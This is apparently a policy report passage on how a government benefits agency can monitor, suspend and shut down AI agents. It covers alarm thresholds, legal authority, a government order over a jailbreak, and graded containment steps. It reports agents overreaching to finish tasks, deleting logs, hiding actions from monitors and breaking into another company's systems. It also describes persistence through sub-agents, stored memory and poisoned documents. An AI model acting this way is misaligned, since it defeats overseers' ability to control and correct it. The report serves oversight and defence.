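Some mitigating conditions written for people would be dangerous if an agency applied them unchanged to AI systems. The guideline on information technology makes allowance for minor misuse committed only to get the organisation's work done more efficiently. AI agents tend to go wrong in this way. AISI concluded that its agents acted as they did to complete the task, so an agency that accepted efficiency as an excuse would excuse most overreach.

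The passage of time also counts in a person's favour, since people mature and circumstances change. It should not count in an AI system's favour if the agency is still running the same version of the model with the same instructions and tools.

Unclear instructions deserve some weight, as they do for people, because they show that the agency was partly at fault. But the agency needs evidence that better instructions solve the problem, and in the September test they didn't solve it completely.

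The other ten guidelines have no real counterpart in an agent's conduct:

- An agent has no sex life, does not drink or take drugs, and has no debts, so the guidelines on sexual behaviour, alcohol, drugs and finances do not apply.
- Psychological conditions call for a clinician's opinion about a human patient. An agency can deal with erratic output as a malfunction.
- Allegiance and foreign preference concern a citizen's loyalty. Foreign influence and outside activities concern personal ties and competing jobs. An agency may well worry about who owns the developer or who else uses the model, but it should ask those questions when it buys the system.
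- Criminal conduct presupposes someone a court could convict. If an agent does something that would be a crime for a person, the agency can treat it as misuse of information or technology.

### How serious the behaviour is

The guidelines help identify bad conduct but not rank it. Some researchers have proposed scales for ranking AI incidents, though mostly for disasters much larger than misconduct by a benefits agent. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out three classes of incident, each with its own set of responses. It separates "adversarial" incidents, in which an AI system intentionally undermines human control, from "accidental" ones, such as many systems interacting too fast for anyone to supervise.

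Class 0 covers local measures. For an adversarial incident, these include closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. For an accidental one, they include automatic kill switches, sandboxes (closed environments that keep a program away from other systems) and points at which a person must approve the next step. Class 1 extends to shutting down networks, cutting off the AI's computing power and emergency shutdowns by regulators. In Class 2, governments would shut down critical infrastructure such as electricity, and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

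Only Class 0 would be useful to a single agency, and strictly speaking even that class doesn't apply, because Gruetzemacher's definition of a loss of control covers only cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The benefits agency can regain control by disabling an account, but it might still borrow his distinction between types of response. If the agent pays claims twice, an automatic cut-off can stop the payments, and staff can reset the cut-off quickly once they have fixed the bug. If the agent has been deleting logs, staff should keep it off until they have dealt with the cause, because switching it back on before then would restore the danger.

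Gruetzemacher also describes earlier proposals from 2025. At the research organisation RAND, Somani and colleagues wrote an emergency preparedness framework that focuses on organisations' readiness and coordination, and Boudreaux and colleagues outlined how governments could begin to plan. At Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, Stix and colleagues wrote a more specific playbook with its own classification of incidents, and Gruetzemacher built on it. All three define lost control more broadly than he does, so they could cover smaller incidents. But RAND's work, as he describes it, is about preparing institutions, and an official couldn't use it to decide whether a wrong payment justifies a suspension.

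Ortega, a colleague of Stix's at Apollo, makes a more usable proposal in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). Before releasing a powerful system, developers would write a "national security case", a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that the system poses no unacceptable threat. Any event that weakened one of those claims would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours. Ortega modelled the scheme on the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, where near misses also count as incidents.

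His proposal is limited to extreme threats from publicly released systems, but a benefits agency could use the same method. Suppose its case for the agent includes the claim that the agent never attempts a payment above its cap. If the agent attempts one and the payment system blocks it, no money is lost and the event scores zero on a scale of harm. But the claim is now false, and the agency has a reason to act before the agent tries something the payment system doesn't block.

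An agency could rank incidents that cause harm by whether it can undo the harm. Staff can restore a corrupted case record from a backup. They may recover a mistaken payment, though perhaps not if the recipient has already spent it on rent. They cannot undo the disclosure of a medical file to a stranger.

### How much evidence is enough

An estimate of the harm also helps to settle how sure officials must be before they act. Suppose a suspension costs the agency C, in overtime and late payments. If the agent stays on, there is a probability p that it will cause harm H, which the suspension would have averted. A suspension costs C for certain, and leaving the agent on costs p × H on average. The agency should therefore suspend when p × H is greater than C, or in other words when

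p > C / H

If a suspension costs $50,000 and the harm would cost $2 million, the agency should suspend the agent when the probability of harm exceeds 2.5%. It should therefore suspend even if there is a 97% chance that nothing is wrong. Clearance officials reach a similar result when they resolve doubts in favour of national security, but their standard doesn't account for the cost of a mistaken suspension.

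Suppose a monitoring program catches 95% of bad sessions (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of good ones (its false-positive rate), and that one session in 10,000 is bad. In a million sessions, 100 would be bad, and the program would catch 95 of them. It would also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 good sessions. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or about 0.9%, would be real.

One alarm therefore falls well short of the 2.5% threshold for a full suspension. On average, suspending the whole agent would avert about $19,000 of harm at a cost of $50,000. The agency could instead remove the agent's right to make payments and have it prepare them for a caseworker to approve. If that costs $5,000 and averts the same harm, the threshold drops to 0.25%, and a single alarm is more than enough.

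If both steps prevent the same harm, the agency should choose the cheaper one, however strong the evidence is. A full suspension is worth the extra $45,000 only if it prevents further harm. For example, if only a full suspension would stop the agent from doing $1 million of damage to case records, the agency should choose it once the probability of that damage exceeds 4.5%.

A second alarm of the same quality would raise the probability that the session is bad from 0.9% to about 47%, provided its errors are independent of the first alarm's. Two programs that read the same log will often make the same mistake, so a caseworker who phones the claimant may add more evidence than another program would.

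These figures are invented, and the calculation depends on several assumptions that can easily fail.

This analysis considers one alarm at a time, but an agency running 10,000 sessions a day would get about 101 alarms, or one every 14 minutes. If staff take longer than that to clear each one, the agent will hardly ever have its payment rights, and the cost could reach $500,000 a day. It would be better to hold only the flagged session's payments while someone checks them. The daily totals are also a useful check on the inputs, since one bad session a day, at a cost of $2 million, would be a reason not to run the agent at all.

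The 2.5% threshold assumes that the agency acts in time. AISI's agents began misbehaving on July 25, and the alarm came on July 28. Over three full days, the benefits agent could make 86,400 changes. If half the harm has already happened when the alarm sounds, a suspension averts only $1 million of harm and the threshold doubles to 5%. The agency most needs a faster alarm, although it might also need better evidence for a suspension in that case.

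It also assumes that the chosen step works, but taking away payment rights would not stop an agent from leaking medical files. And p should be the probability of harm, whereas an alarm gives at best the probability that a session is bad. The example treats the two as equal, even though many bad sessions would do little damage.

The error rates are the weakest inputs, because no developer or agency seems to have published them for an alarm of this kind. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic has said that its internal systems would have flagged the July behaviour immediately, but that is not a measured error rate. The closest published numbers come from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which describes a search of old transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found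 three incidents but missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, just under 2%, and a Claude model reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The first scan looked for signs of internet access, not misconduct, so the 2% isn't a false-positive rate. The method would also suit an agency, which could use a fast, broad filter to select cases for a slower, more careful check. That check should still finish before a payment goes out.

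The agency also cannot use the 29.2% from AISI's September test as its own rate of bad sessions. AISI measured that rate in one model, with its filters off, in a scenario AISI had built to see whether the model would attack.

Money is a poor measure of some harms. If a claimant can't buy food because a payment is late, that harm may not appear in the agency's accounts, and the delay could come from the agent's mistake or from its suspension. The agency should estimate the harm from both before it sets its thresholds, preferably with advice from people who know the claimants.

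Interference with oversight should trigger a full suspension without any calculation. The agency estimated its alarm's 95% sensitivity on sessions with complete logs, so that estimate no longer holds if an agent has edited its logs. Staff also can't work out p from records the agent may have changed.

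## Who may order a suspension

The first person to see an alarm at the benefits agency may be a security analyst on a night shift. Depending on the agency's rules, she can disable the agent's account herself or must wake someone more senior. If the agency has followed NIST's advice on incident response, its policy already names the roles that may disconnect equipment. But that policy probably concerns hacked machines, and she may not be sure it covers an agent that is running normally but paying the wrong people.

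The system owner can take away the agent's tools, and the authorizing official can revoke the authorization to operate. Others outside the agency can also stop the agent, including its developer, the government's cybersecurity agency and a judge. No US rule appears to coordinate these powers or settle who decides when their holders disagree.

### The duty to discontinue non-compliant AI

The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) requires US civilian agencies to stop using some AI systems. If a high-impact use of AI doesn't comply with a set of minimum practices, "the agency must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality".

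A use is high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, including their access to government services. The benefits agent would almost certainly qualify. It could qualify even if a caseworker approved every decision, because human oversight doesn't exempt a system.

The seven minimum practices require an agency to test the AI before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and keep it under suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. The agency must also offer people a human review or an appeal where appropriate, and let the public give feedback. Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document that they follow these practices.

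The duty to stop therefore depends on whether the agency followed the practices, and only indirectly on what the AI did. If the benefits agency has followed all seven and its agent then opens medical records it has no reason to read, the agency could argue that it is still compliant. OMB also requires a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that isn't performing "at an appropriate level", and agencies must stop using it if they can't properly mitigate the risk. Those requirements would cover the agent if the agency accepts that opening records without a reason is a failure of performance even when the claims are processed correctly.

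An agency's chief AI officer can waive some or all of the practices for a particular system after finding, in writing, that following them would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer can't delegate this power, must recertify each waiver every year and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must normally publish a summary with the reasons. A benefits agency might seek a waiver on the ground of critical operations, since claimants depend on its payments. That waiver would remove the agency's duty to stop using a faulty agent in the kind of service where it could hurt the most people.

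Small, short pilot programmes are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. OMB's memorandum also doesn't cover AI that is a component of a national security system. Intelligence agencies don't have to follow the minimum practices, although OMB encourages them to.

OMB places the duty to discontinue on "the agency", so each agency must decide who gives the order. The chief AI officer is an obvious candidate. According to *Memo 25-21* (2025), AGORA's unofficial copy of the text, that officer advises the agency head on AI and oversees compliance with the rules on AI risk. The officer can also revoke a waiver at any time, which would restore the duty to discontinue.

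The authorizing official acts through a separate process, which OMB left unchanged. At CMS that official is the chief information officer, and an agency may choose its chief information officer as its chief AI officer, so one person could hold both powers. If different people hold them, the chief AI officer might conclude that the AI must stop while the authorizing official still considers the risk acceptable. The duty to discontinue should then prevail, because an authorization permits the agency to run a system but doesn't require it to.

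### Orders from outside the agency

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, can issue directives that bind civilian agencies. In December 2020, after hackers had corrupted updates to a network-management program called SolarWinds Orion, CISA ordered agencies to disconnect or power down the affected versions immediately. It could presumably order the same for an AI agent with a serious security flaw. But its directives deal with threats to information security, so they probably wouldn't cover an agent that settles claims badly without exceeding its authorized access. They don't cover national security systems either.

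A court can stop an agency's AI system if its use breaks the law. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a Dutch government system that searched for likely benefit fraud. The court found that the law behind SyRI gave too little protection to private life, and the government then stopped using the system. The ruling came nearly two years after campaigners started the case.

An American judge can issue a temporary order much faster than that, but somebody first has to learn of the fault and show that it harms them. Claimants couldn't rely on M-25-21, because it creates no rights for the public. They would need another legal ground, such as benefits law or the constitutional right to a fair procedure.

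The developer can often act faster than a court or CISA, because it hosts the model and may notice the same fault at several customers. Its contract with the agency determines whether it may act without asking. The developer knows less than the agency about how a suspension would affect claimants, so a good contract would let it cut off the model immediately for dangerous faults and require it to call the agency first for all others.

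### Military and intelligence systems

The President wants to remove developers' power to stop models used in national security systems. The White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on June 5, requires defence and intelligence agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that their people depend on. Companies must also be unable to materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

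The sentence is ambiguous, because the words about approval might apply only to modifications or also to shutdowns. If they apply to both, a developer could keep an off switch as long as it couldn't use the switch without permission.

As far as the law permits, agencies must also terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year for operational or other reasons, and must report each one to the President's advisers. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that observers largely see this requirement as a response to the Pentagon's legal battle with Anthropic.

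There is a strong case for the rule. A commander shouldn't lose a system halfway through an operation because a company objects to the mission or changes its terms of service. Elected leaders, unlike a software company's managers, answer to voters for how the armed forces act. An enemy could also hack a remote off switch.

But the developer may be the only one who knows that a model is faulty, because it can see problems across many customers and usually keeps testing a model after release. If it discovered that one version occasionally inserts a security hole when writing code, it would want to withdraw that version everywhere on the same day. Under the strict reading of NSPM-11, it would have to leave that version running in military systems, where a mistake could do the most harm, until somebody in government acted. Even a routine repair might count as a material modification.

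The rule makes sense only if the government can itself stop the system and always has somebody available to receive the developer's warning. NSPM-11 requires systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". The definition does not specify who must have this ability or how quickly they must be able to use it.

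Contracts can't fully deliver what the President asked for, because a company that hosts a model can always switch it off, whatever it has promised. To remove that ability, an agency would have to run a copy on its own machines, and it might then lose the developer's monitoring.

NSPM-11 also defines "AI incident response", which covers how agencies prepare for, detect, analyse, remedy and recover from degraded performance or lost or leaked data, whether the cause is an accident or an attack. The definition doesn't clearly cover an agent that performs well while exceeding its authority. This has little effect for now, because the term appears nowhere else in the published memorandum.

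A policy on governing AI in national security systems and a classified annex were also due within 90 days, by September 3. The President asked for the policy to be as consistent as appropriate with M-25-21, so it could extend the duty to discontinue to these systems. It is unclear whether the policy has come out. Some of the rules will stay secret because the annex is classified. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC accuses the administration of paying only "lip service" to civil liberties.

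The other document was a revision of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons. No revision appears to have been public by early December. The 2023 version includes a principle that the department should be able to deactivate deployed systems that behave in unintended ways, so the Pentagon already accepts that someone in the military must be able to shut them down. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, called for updated definitions because there is no agreed meaning of "autonomous weapons".

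### The order that took down Fable 5

A week after the President signed NSPM-11, the government forced a commercial AI model offline. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. Perez explains in *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how people interrupt dangerous systems, that Fable 5 was the same model as Claude Mythos 5 with added filters. The filters passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies, under a programme it ran with the government.

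At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. The directive required the company to cut off access to both models for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

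Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had been available to hundreds of millions of people. The company's other models kept running.

Anthropic disputed the evidence the same day. It had received only a verbal account, but understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and reported that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before release and found no method that bypassed them broadly. Anthropic argued that holding every developer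 to this standard would essentially end new releases of the most advanced models.

Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the problem. The government never published the directive or a specific finding, so outsiders can't tell whether the danger justified the order. The legal basis is also unclear. Perez points out that an executive order issued the week before recognised the risks of advanced AI and AI agents but gave nobody the power to halt a deployment.

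Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that a set of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated jailbreak, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, 19 days after the order. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

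A person who loses a clearance can normally expect written reasons, a chance to reply and an appeal, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate its return. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Export control was also poorly suited to the problem, because it restricts access by foreigners and a jailbreak works just as well for an American. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls against advanced models and advises developers to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have obeyed the order and still left the jailbreak available to every US citizen.

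An agency whose agent ran on Fable 5 would have lost its model that Friday evening through no fault of its own. NSPM-11 wouldn't have helped, because it was written for cases where a company disables a model, and here the government gave the order.

The government also has informal influence over developers. In the same month, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6, under protest, at the government's request. According to Perez, the request rested on voluntary agreements, so OpenAI could have refused.

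### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives on July 23. The bill would allow the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, to order a company to restrict or shut down a powerful AI system.

The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary would update these definitions every year. Covered companies would have to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off particular accounts or all users, and shut the whole system down.

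Before issuing an emergency order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds, and none of them counts if it happens during structured testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct that the developer or operator didn't intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage
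- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

These conditions vary greatly in seriousness. An agent that deleted its logs could meet the third without causing any financial loss, while one that mistakenly paid out $90 million would fall short of the second and might meet none of the others.

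The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. CISA would also have to consider requiring companies to prepare graduated measures for use when there is evidence of a credible risk. Companies could slow the system down, disable one of its capabilities, suspend it, shut it down, or move users to a backup or an earlier version. CISA would have to take into account the risk of such a measure disrupting critical infrastructure.

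A company that received an order would have to preserve the model and its records, tell users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then check compliance itself, and the Secretary would report to Congress. The company could object, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime.

| Step | Time limit in the bill |
|---|---|
| Company asks the Secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order |
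| Secretary decides; silence counts as a refusal | 5 days after the request |
| Company petitions the federal appeals court in Washington | 60 days after the order |

After notice and an opportunity for a hearing, penalties could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. Companies would have 30 days to correct trivial violations and technical defects without penalty.

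The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on January 3. If it doesn't pass by then, he will be better placed to push it next year, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post.

In *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), Lieu's office argues that the bill would address the problems behind two recent cases: the Fable 5 order, for which officials had to use export law "awkwardly", and the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The emergency power might not have applied to either case. The jailbreak in the Fable 5 case had caused no known harm, and a user who tricks a model into helping him hasn't necessarily made it pursue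 an unintended goal. The break-in began inside a test, and Broadband Breakfast asks whether the bill's exclusion for testing would apply to it. The sponsors could reply that the test ended once the agents had reached another company's computers, but it would be better to write that into the bill.

Some people will object that the power is too weak because an emergency order has to wait for an incident. In June the government acted on a risk, which this bill would not have allowed if the only evidence was a jailbreak. But with a lower threshold, an official could shut down a company's main product on a suspicion like the one Anthropic disputed. It might be better to allow milder measures, such as disabling one capability, on evidence of a credible risk, and keep full shutdowns for incidents.

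Companies might also fear that an administration would use the power against a developer it dislikes. The bill offers them some protection through the court and the report to Congress, but the official who issues an order is also the one who reconsiders it. A company losing millions of dollars a day might have to give in long before a court ruled.

Supporters dispute that off switches would slow the industry down. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which backs the bill, argues that if developers can control their products, customers will trust them more and give them riskier work. That seems plausible for customers like the benefits agency, which has to explain its mistakes to the public.

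Perez objects more generally that the phrase "kill switch" makes stopping an AI system sound like an engineering problem, when lawmakers mainly have to decide who may stop it, what evidence they need and who reviews their decision. Despite its title, the bill covers all three points, but it has no procedure for deciding when a company may switch the system back on.

The benefits agency wouldn't be a covered company, since it doesn't sell AI. The order would go to the developer, which might have thousands of other customers. CISA could ask the developer to suspend only the agency's account, but the agency could do that itself more quickly.

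A rival bill, the Frontier Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) also describes the planned Stop Rogue AI Act, which would ask NIST for ways to discover and control AI agents. If Congress passed both the Kill Switch Act and the Frontier Act as they stand, two departments could give the same developer conflicting orders.

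### European and British rules

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to what a deploying agency needs. It classes as high-risk the AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Article 14 requires the developer to design such a system so that the people overseeing it can halt it in a safe state with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure".

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the organisation has "reason to consider" that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the regulator without undue delay. This duty depends on the danger, whereas the American duty depends on whether the agency has completed the required practices. "Reason to consider"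 is a low standard of evidence, closer to the one clearance officials use.

The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest, and the Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Perez also criticises Article 14 for leaving hard questions open, including what counts as a safe state and who is accountable if nobody presses the button in time. For the benefits agent, a safe state might mean that it finishes the record it is writing and starts no new payment, but the law leaves the agency and the developer to decide this.

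The United Kingdom has no comparable AI law. A department can withdraw its own system, and the data protection regulator can order an organisation to stop using personal data in a particular way. Such an order would halt a benefits agent that misused claimants' records, because the agent couldn't process claims without personal data. But the regulator needs time to investigate, so the department would still have to decide first whether to suspend the agent.

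### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez examined forty legal and policy instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven had binding requirements about stopping an AI system. None of them fully covered how the people involved should coordinate, what records they must preserve and when the system may run again.

He also studied about 1,400 real incidents in which AI had caused harm. Two language models from different developers separately classified each incident, following a protocol he had fixed in advance. The models classified about 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained after exclusions as cases where nobody had stopped the system.

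When a system could have been stopped but wasn't, the models also classified what was missing. For informational, economic and societal harms, it was mostly legal authority or an institution to exercise that authority. For physical harms and for AI agents, it was mostly the technical ability to stop the system. A benefits agency that gave its analyst clear authority would therefore have solved only part of the problem, perhaps the smaller part.

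The 80% figure may be unreliable for two reasons. A language model that reads a description of an incident can't tell whether nobody stopped the system or the writer didn't mention that somebody did. Two models also learn from much of the same text, so they can make the same mistake. Their agreement shows that they classify incidents consistently, but only a comparison with careful human judgments could show that they are usually right. Fixing the protocol in advance prevents a researcher from adjusting the rules to get a better result, but it doesn't correct either error.

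A collection of harmful incidents may leave out faulty systems that staff stopped before anyone was hurt, so an agency can't use the figure to estimate how likely its own staff are to act in time. The judgments about whether a stop had been possible are probably less reliable than the 80%, since they concern something that never happened.

Still, the survey of laws doesn't depend on these classifications and supports the same broad conclusion. If an agency waits for the law to specify who may stop its agent, it will probably wait a long time.

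### A proposed division of powers

Allowing everyone to stop an agent doesn't ensure that someone will. Perez describes how Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026, and his shirt tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes, riders walked past a marked stop button that any of them could have pressed. He died ten days later. An agency should therefore name one person on each shift who must stop its agent when a trigger occurs.

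No government appears to have adopted a full scheme for this. The benefits agency could divide the powers as follows.

| Who may suspend at once | What they may suspend | Who must confirm | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any caseworker | A single claim and its payment | The shift supervisor | End of the shift |
| The security analyst on duty | The agent's tools, its account or every instance | The system owner or a deputy | 1 hour |
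| The system owner | The whole AI system | The authorizing official or a deputy | 24 hours |
| The developer | The model, if it finds a dangerous fault | The authorizing official or a deputy | 4 hours |

Every suspension would take effect before anyone confirmed it. An analyst who spent an hour seeking permission could let the agent make another 1,200 changes. If she wrongly stops the whole agent, the agency loses the agent's work until the authorizing official approves a restart, so she should remove only a tool or two when that would be enough. The agency should promise not to punish honest mistakes, or she may hesitate.

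The system owner shouldn't be able to end a full suspension alone, because the owner is responsible for getting claims paid on time and may be too eager to restart the agent. If the owner disagrees with the analyst, the agent should stay off while the authorizing official decides, with the chief AI officer's advice. NIST doesn't let the authorizing official delegate risk acceptance. A deputy should still be able to confirm a suspension, because doing so doesn't mean accepting any new risk from the agent, but the official would have to approve a restart personally.

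If nobody answers by the deadline, the suspension should continue and the question should go to the next person up. Otherwise an agent could come back on just because a manager was asleep. The Kill Switch Act similarly leaves the order in force if nobody responds. After three days, the authorizing official should have to give written reasons for continuing or ending the suspension, so that a forgotten one doesn't last for weeks. The chief AI officer should decide within the same three days whether M-25-21 requires the agency to discontinue the system.

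CISA and the courts would keep their existing powers, and the agency should obey their orders immediately and contest them afterwards. The agency would also need a contact at CISA for faults that might affect other agencies, because its authorizing official can shut down only the agency's own system.

A national security agency would need a different arrangement with the developer. The developer would report a dangerous fault to a duty officer with the authority to stop the system, who would have an hour to stop it or record a reason for keeping it on. There could be a good reason to keep it on during a military operation, but a commander who accepts the risk should at least know that the model is faulty.

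## How to stop the system and keep the service running

Someone with the authority to stop the benefits agent still has to decide how much of it to shut down. The fault may continue through another tool if she removes only one, but shutting down every instance also delays claims that the fault didn't affect.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out an early toolkit of graded measures for companies that host their own advanced AI models. It draws on cybersecurity and on a list of safety controls that other researchers published earlier that year. In this scheme, developers can block particular users, limit how often anyone uses the model, disable features, forbid certain uses or shut the model down. They can combine these measures and set some to trigger automatically.

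O'Brien and colleagues wanted a range of options because shutting a model down gets harder as more people depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, before many products depended on either. The researchers worried that companies would hesitate much longer over a model that thousands of businesses used. In one of their invented scenarios, the developer cuts the number of prompts allowed per hour for everyone except pre-approved customers such as emergency services.

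An agency that rents a model can't change the model itself, but it controls the accounts, tools and networks around it, so it can take its own measures, from mild to severe.

### Eight steps, from mildest to strongest

Under **closer monitoring**, staff record more of what the agent does and read a larger sample of those records. The agent keeps running, along with every tool, helper program and scheduled job. This takes staff time and some storage. It suits an alarm too weak to justify stronger action under the comparison of probability and cost described earlier.

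**Read-only access** means the agent's database account can no longer change records. The agent can still read a claimant's file and could send it somewhere it shouldn't go. Any payments made through a separate account also continue. New claims pile up, although the agent can draft decisions for caseworkers to enter.

**Removal of single tools.** If the agent has been paying the wrong people, staff can take away its payment tool and leave the rest. They should block its access in the payment system, because an agent that is only told not to use the tool can still use it. Even without the tool, the agent could still misdirect money. For example, it could change the bank details in a claimant's record, and the agency's monthly payment run would then send the money to the wrong account.

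The order of these steps is only rough. Read-only access is a mild restriction for an agent that mostly looks things up, but for the benefits agent, whose job is to write data, it is more severe than losing one tool.

The agency can require **human approval for each action**, so that a caseworker accepts or rejects whatever the agent proposes. This stops any error the caseworker notices and doesn't affect the agent's reading, planning or memory. An agent that makes 20 writes a minute would produce 1,200 requests an hour, and if each takes two minutes to check, the agency needs 40 caseworkers at once. Many of them would soon approve requests without reading them. If only one write in 20 is a payment and the agency checks only payments, two caseworkers can keep up.

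Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, told a conference in October 2026 that cuts to staff and contract support had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He would let agents run without a person only if they had minimal privileges and the agency had good risk management, a thorough analysis of its networks and a buffer zone between its internal systems and the outside. At the same event, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection favoured keeping humans in the loop.

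Rojas was talking about normal operation, but an agency as short-staffed as his would also struggle to add approvals in an emergency. His conditions limit the damage a faulty agent can do, but they don't provide anyone to check or take over its work. Such an agency should plan to remove tools or credentials instead of adding approvals.

**Withdrawing the agent's credentials** stops it from logging in to the case database or the payment system. Its instances keep running, and any helper agents with their own credentials may keep running too. The service stops, except for work that needs no login.

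**Network isolation.** Technicians block all traffic to and from the machines that run the agent. This prevents the agent from using its credentials on other systems, including credentials nobody knew it had. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the agent can no longer reach it and stalls, but the agent's process stays in the machine's memory, where investigators can examine it. Isolation does not stop jobs the agent has already started on other systems, and it may cut off unrelated programs on the same machines.

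**Shutdown of all instances.** Technicians turn off the software that automatically replaces failed instances and save the logs, then end every instance. The shutdown may leave a case half finished, for example marked "paid" although no payment was made. Claims wait until somebody else can process them.

**Withdrawing a hosted model** is up to the developer, though NSPM-11 may restrict this for national security systems. O'Brien and colleagues' strongest measures go further and include destroying the model, or barring its return until an independent review approves it. Withdrawal affects customers of all kinds because it stops every system that depends on the model, including many that have no fault. It doesn't stop copies that other organisations run on their own machines.

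### What a shutdown can miss

An agent can leave things behind that outlast its process. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, lists places where an attacker's influence can persist, including access tokens, the agent's memory, its working files, the index of documents it searches and other agents. The survey is about attackers, but an ordinary fault could persist in most of the same places. Staff would need to check these places for anything the benefits agent left behind.

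| What may remain | Why it survives | What staff should do |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-agents, which the agent started to handle part of a task | They run as separate processes, sometimes with separate credentials | Trace everything the agent started and revoke those permissions too |
| Scheduled jobs | Another system's timer starts them | Find and disable the jobs the agent created |
| Stored memory | The agent saved notes for later sessions | Keep a copy as evidence and stop any new instance from loading it |
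| Poisoned documents | A claimant's letter with hidden instructions is still in the document index | Remove it from the index before any agent searches there again |
| Queued payments | The payment system is holding them for the bank | Freeze the queue |
| Copies at other agencies | Each agency runs its own deployment | Warn them, since the agency can't stop their systems |

Staff need to know in advance which sub-agents and scheduled jobs may keep running after the agent is stopped, because these are hard to trace during an incident. The simplest precaution is to make the agent start them only through one service that records each one.

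### How to revoke credentials

A credential, such as a password, key or token, proves that a program may use another system. Under OAuth, the standard that NIST is considering for agents, the agent's software obtains an access token from a central server and sends it to the case database with each request. When the token expires, the software requests another, often with a longer-lived refresh token.

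To revoke all of this, an administrator would do roughly the following:

1. Disable the agent's identity on the central server and cancel its refresh tokens, so that it can't get new access tokens.
2. Cancel the access tokens it already has. Some databases check each token with the central server and will reject a cancelled one at once. Others check only the token's digital signature and expiry time, so they will accept it until it expires.
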